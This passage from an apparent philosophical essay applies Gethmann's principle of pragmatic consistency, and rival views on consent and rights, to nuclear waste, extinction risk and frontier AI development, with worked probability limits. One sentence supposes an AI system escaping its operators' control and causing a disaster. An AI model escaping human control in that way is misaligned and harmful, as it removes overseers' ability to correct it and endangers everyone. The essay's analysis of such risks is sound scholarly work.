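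Fischhoff's own standard is that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. For a single person, this often agrees with Gethmann's principle. If driving is worthwhile for her, its benefits exceed its risks on a common scale (B₁ > R₁). If flying has at least as much benefit and no more risk (B₂ ≥ B₁ and R₂ ≤ R₁), then B₂ > R₂, and flying is worthwhile too. But if her first choice was a bad one, as it is for a smoker who wishes she could stop, the two standards can conflict, because Gethmann's principle can require her to accept another risk that outweighs its benefits.

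Fischhoff's standard is stricter for a whole community. He compares a middle-aged worker who lives by the factory gate because housing is cheap there with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. We can't infer anything about the child from the worker's choice, and the factory's benefits have to outweigh its risks for each of them.

Fischhoff admits that nobody could consult every citizen about every technology, and that people with a veto would hold out for more compensation than they need. He would therefore ask only that a technology satisfy people with reasonable attitudes to risk. He suggests that running a greater risk to avoid a smaller one may be a sign of unreasonable caution, as when someone risks malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide. A traveller who drives from Hamburg to Munich because she is afraid of flying does the same. So Fischhoff still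 has a use for something close to Gethmann's principle, even though he would rather drop the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

### Consent and rights

If people's habits do not entitle others to expose them to new risks, their consent might. Nida-Rümelin approaches this through a calculation. A healthy middle-aged person has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. An extra risk of one in a million, about the chance of being killed by lightning, raises this by only 1 per cent. Studies of nuclear power put the added risk for people living near a reactor at about that level. This seems tolerable and is far below the risk most drivers accept, but across 80 million Germans it would mean 80 deaths a year. If we knew who the 80 were, the law would not let anyone sacrifice them for economic gain. Nida-Rümelin concludes that the distribution of a risk matters as well as its size.

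He also argues from autonomy that even if a smoker is badly wrong about the danger, others may not force him to stop for his own good, because responsible adults decide such things for themselves. This is a strong objection to the permissive reading of Gethmann's principle. The driver who refuses to fly may be inconsistent, and her friends may tell her so, but her inconsistency does not give them the right to decide for her.

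Hansson proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something outweighs it. He thinks that, except in unusual cases, only the person's own interest should outweigh it. A company that wants to expose someone to a risk would have to explain why that person in particular should bear it. Showing that the risk is small, or that society gains on balance, would not be enough.

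Wagner thinks a strict requirement of consent would forbid ordinary activities. Someone with a mild case of flu would have to ask permission from everyone she met, since flu kills several thousand people a year. People may well want better protection against it, but they do not want a general quarantine. Air passengers endanger people on the ground, including some who have never flown and some who object to flying. Wagner also points out that no society can spend without limit on preventing road deaths, so everyone has to weigh lives against money somewhere.

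Wagner aimed these points at Nida-Rümelin's earlier work, which made the consent of the affected person essential wherever a risk threatens basic rights. In his 2006 lecture, Nida-Rümelin said that asking every individual for consent would end technological development, because somebody would always refuse. He leaves decisions such as legislation and public funding to democratic institutions. Wagner's objection therefore rules out giving everyone a veto, but not giving them weaker rights.

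Klaus Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) develops a position of this kind, starting, like Gethmann, from Kant. People have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason. They also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because otherwise they could hardly act. Steigleder therefore distinguishes risks to freedom from risks to well-being. A general ban on risks to freedom would restrict people's actions too much, but a general permission for risks to well-being would leave the people affected with too little protection, so whoever imposes a risk to well-being needs a sufficient reason. Going to the shops with a cold would presumably count as a risk to freedom, and building an incinerator as a risk to well-being.

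Gethmann's principle could still have a modest role in such a theory. If the residents already choose to run equal risks for no greater benefit, that is some evidence that the incinerator would be a tolerable trade-off by their own standards. The operator could offer this evidence as part of a sufficient reason, but he would still have to explain why the incinerator should stand in their valley and what say they had in the decision.

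## What the principle says about catastrophic and AI risk

The people in the incinerator valley are alive and can respond. The principle is much harder to apply when a catastrophe would strike people who do not exist yet, or everyone at once. The lectures that Gethmann lists up to January 2024 include talks on catastrophes, on research that others could misuse and on AI, but he does not seem to have applied the principle to human extinction or to advanced AI. Doing so would extend his idea, and he might not accept the results.

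### People who do not exist yet

Radioactive waste is a long-term danger that Gethmann did study. In *Radioactive Waste*, Streffer, Gethmann and colleagues (2011) examined how to dispose of it and what people today owe to those who will live with it later. VGB PowerTech, an association of power-plant operators, helped fund the study, and two of its staff were among the outside experts the group discussed its plans with. The group states that it worked independently, but some of its conclusions suit the operators. It rejects the demand for immediate action, and it would let others take over disposal from those who produced the waste, if they can do it better and freely accept payment for it.

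Under some ethical theories, a claim counts only if somebody has voiced it, and nobody who will live in the year 5000 can voice one now. Streffer and colleagues reply that having a claim is different from making one. They also refuse to end the obligation to future people after, say, three generations, because a cut-off in time would be as arbitrary as one based on race or religion.

But Streffer and colleagues do not think that our duties to every generation are equally strict. We know so little about the 10,000th generation after us that we can imagine burying the waste ruining its members' lives, and we can also imagine leaving it above ground doing so. If our duties to them were as strict as our duties to our children, it would be wrong to act and wrong not to act, even when our children urgently needed a decision. So the obligation never ends, but it weakens as we know less about the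 people we owe it to. Streffer and colleagues reject discounting it at a fixed yearly rate, because research can improve what we know. They infer that a society that wants to use technology has a duty to investigate the consequences.

Streffer and colleagues do not use the principle of pragmatic consistency in their discussion of acting without knowledge, where a reader might expect it. They say we can only make well-founded guesses about the claims of distant generations and cannot assume those claims will systematically resemble our own. The permissive reading therefore cannot apply to those generations, and the fictive discourse is weaker too, since the imagined opponent may care about things that have not occurred to us. Streffer and colleagues would leave such decisions to institutions with a legitimate mandate and under public control.

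They do use a related idea of consistency elsewhere. Anyone who claims a larger share under a distribution rule must accept the same rule when it later works against them. This test needs no evidence about future people because it applies to the people making the decision. A generation that would have resented inheriting unmarked waste dumps can't consistently leave any behind.

### An extinction risk as large as road traffic

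Now suppose that a technology could kill everyone. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. If p is the yearly probability of extinction, the expected number of deaths equals the road toll when

p × 8,200,000,000 = 1,200,000

This gives a p of about 1 in 7,000. By Gethmann's 1987 reasoning, someone who accepts road traffic would have to accept a yearly extinction risk of that size, and adding the benefit condition would only require the technology to be as useful as the roads. Over a century, the chance of extinction would be

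1 − (1 − 1/7,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4%

The limit for a West German power station depended heavily on whether it came from the national total or from the risk to each person. Here both methods give the same limit, because road traffic and the technology both expose the whole population. Each gives the average person a 1-in-7,000 chance of dying this year.

Yet the two risks are very different. After a year of road deaths, more than 8 billion people are still alive to look after the orphans and build safer roads, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Multiplying probability by harm does not capture this difference, because it gives only the average number of deaths to expect.

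One repair is to count the lives of everyone who would have come later as part of the harm of extinction. If 10 billion people would live in each century for the next million years, that makes 100 trillion people, and the permitted yearly risk falls to about 1 in 83 million. But this figure depends on a guess about how long humanity would otherwise last, and it assumes that preventing a life counts as a harm. Streffer and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the closely related question of whether people have a duty to ensure the survival of the species or may all refuse to have children.

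With numbers this large, almost any far-fetched scenario could dominate the comparison. If extinction means the loss of 100 trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts as much as 100,000 certain deaths. In a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, one commentator worried that with tiny odds "these large numbers might break the math" of expected utility.

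Another repair is to tighten the limit as the harm grows. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He complains that even well-qualified people neglect this rule when they discuss AI. Gethmann's formula already follows it in a mild form, allowing only one-tenth of the probability for ten times as many deaths. A stricter formula might allow only one-hundredth.

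Suppose a country accepts a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Extinction would kill 8.2 million times as many. Gethmann's formula would permit a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 820 million, and the stricter formula would permit about 1 in 7 quadrillion, which nobody could ever verify.

The example also shows that the limit depends heavily on the reference risk. The limit is 1 in 820 million if the reference is one large accident, but 1 in 7,000 if it is road traffic worldwide. The principle allows a developer to choose road traffic as the reference.

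### Extinction as a separate risk class

Gethmann's risk classes could block that choice. If extinction forms a class of its own, no number of road deaths can serve as its measure. But it is then hard to find a reference risk within the class. People live with the possibility of asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, but these risks are given rather than chosen. Among chosen risks, nuclear weapons are probably the best candidate. But only a few governments chose them, many citizens object to them, and even a full nuclear war probably would not kill everyone. Using them as the measure would also revive Perrow's paradox, since AI developers would be entitled to take bigger risks if the arms race became more dangerous.

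Without a reference risk, the principle neither permits nor forbids anything, and the user needs another rule. Rath, who separates catastrophic risks from trivial ones, discusses two candidates. The maximin principle tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The precautionary principle, as he presents it, works in stages and calls for provisionally avoiding unacceptable consequences while the science is uncertain. He considers neither complete. Both would probably be far stricter than 1 in 7,000, but anyone who relies on them has to defend them separately and can no longer simply accuse an opponent of inconsistency.

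Gethmann's rule about compensating the risk-bearers also fails here. Streffer and colleagues find compensation problematic across generations because nobody knows what later people will want. The group would weigh it against preventing or repairing the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer could pay in advance, but if everyone in the world asked for 1,000 euros a year to bear the risk, it would owe 8.2 trillion euros a year.

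### Who acts when an AI system causes harm

To apply the principle to AI, we first have to decide which risks count. For Gethmann, a risk counts only if we can identify both the person who acts and the person affected. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and caused a disaster, it might seem that the machine, not a person, had acted.

In his chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung* (Gethmann, Buxmann and colleagues, 2022), a study of AI in scientific research, Gethmann argues that a machine's "autonomy" is at most a metaphor. Only an agent can set rules for itself, while designers and programmers set the rules for a device, even if it later learns to do its job better within them. So the people who build and release a system remain the agents, and the principle still applies to the risk.

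This settles who is responsible but does not make a disaster less likely, because a machine can do great damage without being an agent. In its joint recommendations, the group warns researchers that machine learning is partly opaque and uncontrollable and deserves only limited trust. In his chapter, Gethmann mainly argues that AI cannot fully replace people in research, based on his view of what knowledge and action are. The book reflects the state of knowledge in January 2021. In lectures on AI in 2022 and 2023, he also asked whether machines can replace people.

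Gethmann also took part in the German Ethics Council's work on AI. The president of the Bundestag asked the council for an opinion in October 2020, and Gethmann stayed in the working group as an external member after his term ended the following February. The resulting opinion, *Mensch und Maschine* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), concentrates on medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. The council asked whether people gain or lose scope for action when they hand tasks to machines. It held that the AI systems available at the time did not understand meaning, and that a "strong" AI with mental states and emotions would be a qualitative leap. Gethmann's membership of the working group does not show that he shared all of these views. They also leave the question of catastrophe open, because a system could be very dangerous without having emotions.

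Developers sometimes argue that it is risky *not* to build advanced AI, because people will die of diseases it could have cured. In Gethmann's terms this is only an inverted risk, unless patients could fairly expect to have the cure. If they could not, preventing their deaths counts as a benefit of going ahead, and the principle provides no way to weigh a larger benefit against a larger risk.

### What chatbot users accept

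An AI company could cite its customers' conduct as some evidence that they accept wrong answers and the occasional leak of private data. That conduct is little evidence that they accept the risk from frontier development, which means building systems more capable than any that exist. A woman can reduce her chance of dying in a crash by leaving her car at home, but deleting her chatbot account leaves her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe practically unchanged. In Gethmann's terms, this risk is given and not chosen, so it cannot serve as a reference risk. She may also know nothing about the risk, or use the chatbot only because her employer insists.

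Her subscription helps pay for the next system. If she knows this and believes that the danger is real, she takes part in imposing a risk on others, much as a motorist does, and this weakens her complaint. But the argument applies only to paying customers who understand what they are paying for, not to their children or to a farmer without internet access.

### What developers may impose

Some developers believe their work could end in catastrophe but carry on because they think the benefits are worth the risk. They can say they run the same risk as everyone else, as the fairness reading requires. That requirement stops the chimney baron because he can escape to the Riviera. But nobody can escape extinction, so any developer willing to risk his own life passes the test, and the fairness reading gives the public hardly any protection.

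The benefits are shared less equally than the risk. If the project succeeds, its owners may become very rich, while most people get a useful product. A better test is whether the developer would accept the same risk from a rival's project in return for what an ordinary customer gains. If he would call that reckless, he cannot consistently expect the public to accept it from him.

Under Kant's test, he must take into account that other firms may also follow his rule. If ten companies each imposed a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 7,000, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 13 per cent. The objection that risks add up is therefore much more serious here than for ten local installations.

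A developer may reply that he has to hurry or a less careful rival will get there first. Streffer and colleagues consider a similar appeal to urgency in the debate about waste. They grant that an emergency can justify imposing things on people that would be unacceptable in longer-term planning, so they want claims of an emergency to be interpreted very restrictively. An AI race seems a doubtful example of an emergency, because the competitors create the urgency themselves and could try to agree on a slower pace.

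Streffer and colleagues deny that anyone can gain the right to represent future people by declaring himself competent or responsible. The same should hold for representing people alive today, who can speak for themselves and whom nobody has asked. So the developer would not gain that right by saying that he understands the technology best and is acting on humanity's behalf.

### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

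If conduct cannot supply a reference risk for AI, the safety limits of other industries might. Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Under the same hourly limit, an AI system that ran continuously for a year would have at most about a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophe.

But an airliner carries perhaps 300 people. Applying the same probability limit to extinction, without accounting for the greater harm, would permit a risk 27 million times larger than the regulators intended. By Gethmann's formula, the equivalent limit for extinction would be about 1 in 3 trillion a year. This is consistent with Price's rule that the required improbability should rise with the size of the disaster.

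The safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 are closer to Gethmann's method. For someone living near a plant, the Commission wanted the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident to be at most 0.1 per cent of the total risk from the other accidents that Americans generally face. Gethmann would allow the new risk to be as large as the reference risk, which is a thousand times the Commission's limit. If a regulator applied the Commission's ratio to extinction, with road traffic as the reference risk, the yearly limit would fall from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 7 million.

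Borrowing these limits for AI assumes, as Gethmann does, that the level of risk tolerated in one field can serve as a measure in another, so Hansson's objection to uniform safety standards applies here too. But the limits have an advantage over Gethmann's reference risks. Regulators decide what risk is acceptable and have to defend that decision in public, so no one has to show that chatbot users have accepted it.

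### When estimates differ

Applying any of these limits requires an estimate of the risk itself. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates on tests and millions of flights. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest only on judgement, and they range from practically zero to well over 10 per cent.

Suppose that optimists put the chance of extinction over the next century at 0.01 per cent and pessimists put it at 10 per cent. The comparison with road traffic permits 1.4 per cent, so the technology passes on the optimists' estimate and fails on the pessimists'. Someone who does not know whom to believe can take a weighted average. If w is the probability that the pessimists are right, the technology passes only if

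10w + 0.01(1 − w) ≤ 1.4

This requires w to be below about 0.14, so anyone who gives the pessimists more than a one-in-seven chance of being right has to reject the technology, even by this very lenient standard.

Gethmann lets people use their own estimates, which is a serious weakness when one person imposes a risk on others. A developer can satisfy the principle by underestimating the danger of his product, and he may profit greatly from doing so. The estimate should therefore come from people who gain nothing from the project.

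Some would say that nobody can quantify the risk. Streffer and colleagues point out that, under complete uncertainty, decision theory recommends indifference between the options. Rath describes a less extreme kind of uncertainty, in which we cannot state the probability but have good grounds for saying that it is above zero. That seems closer to our position with AI. This is still not enough to apply the principle, because nobody has shown that the new risk is no greater than the old one. The developer has to show this, since he is the one appealing to the principle. If he can't, his argument from road traffic fails. That doesn't prove that he should stop, but it gives him a strong reason to investigate the consequences before he goes further, as Streffer and colleagues ask of anyone who wants to use a new technology.
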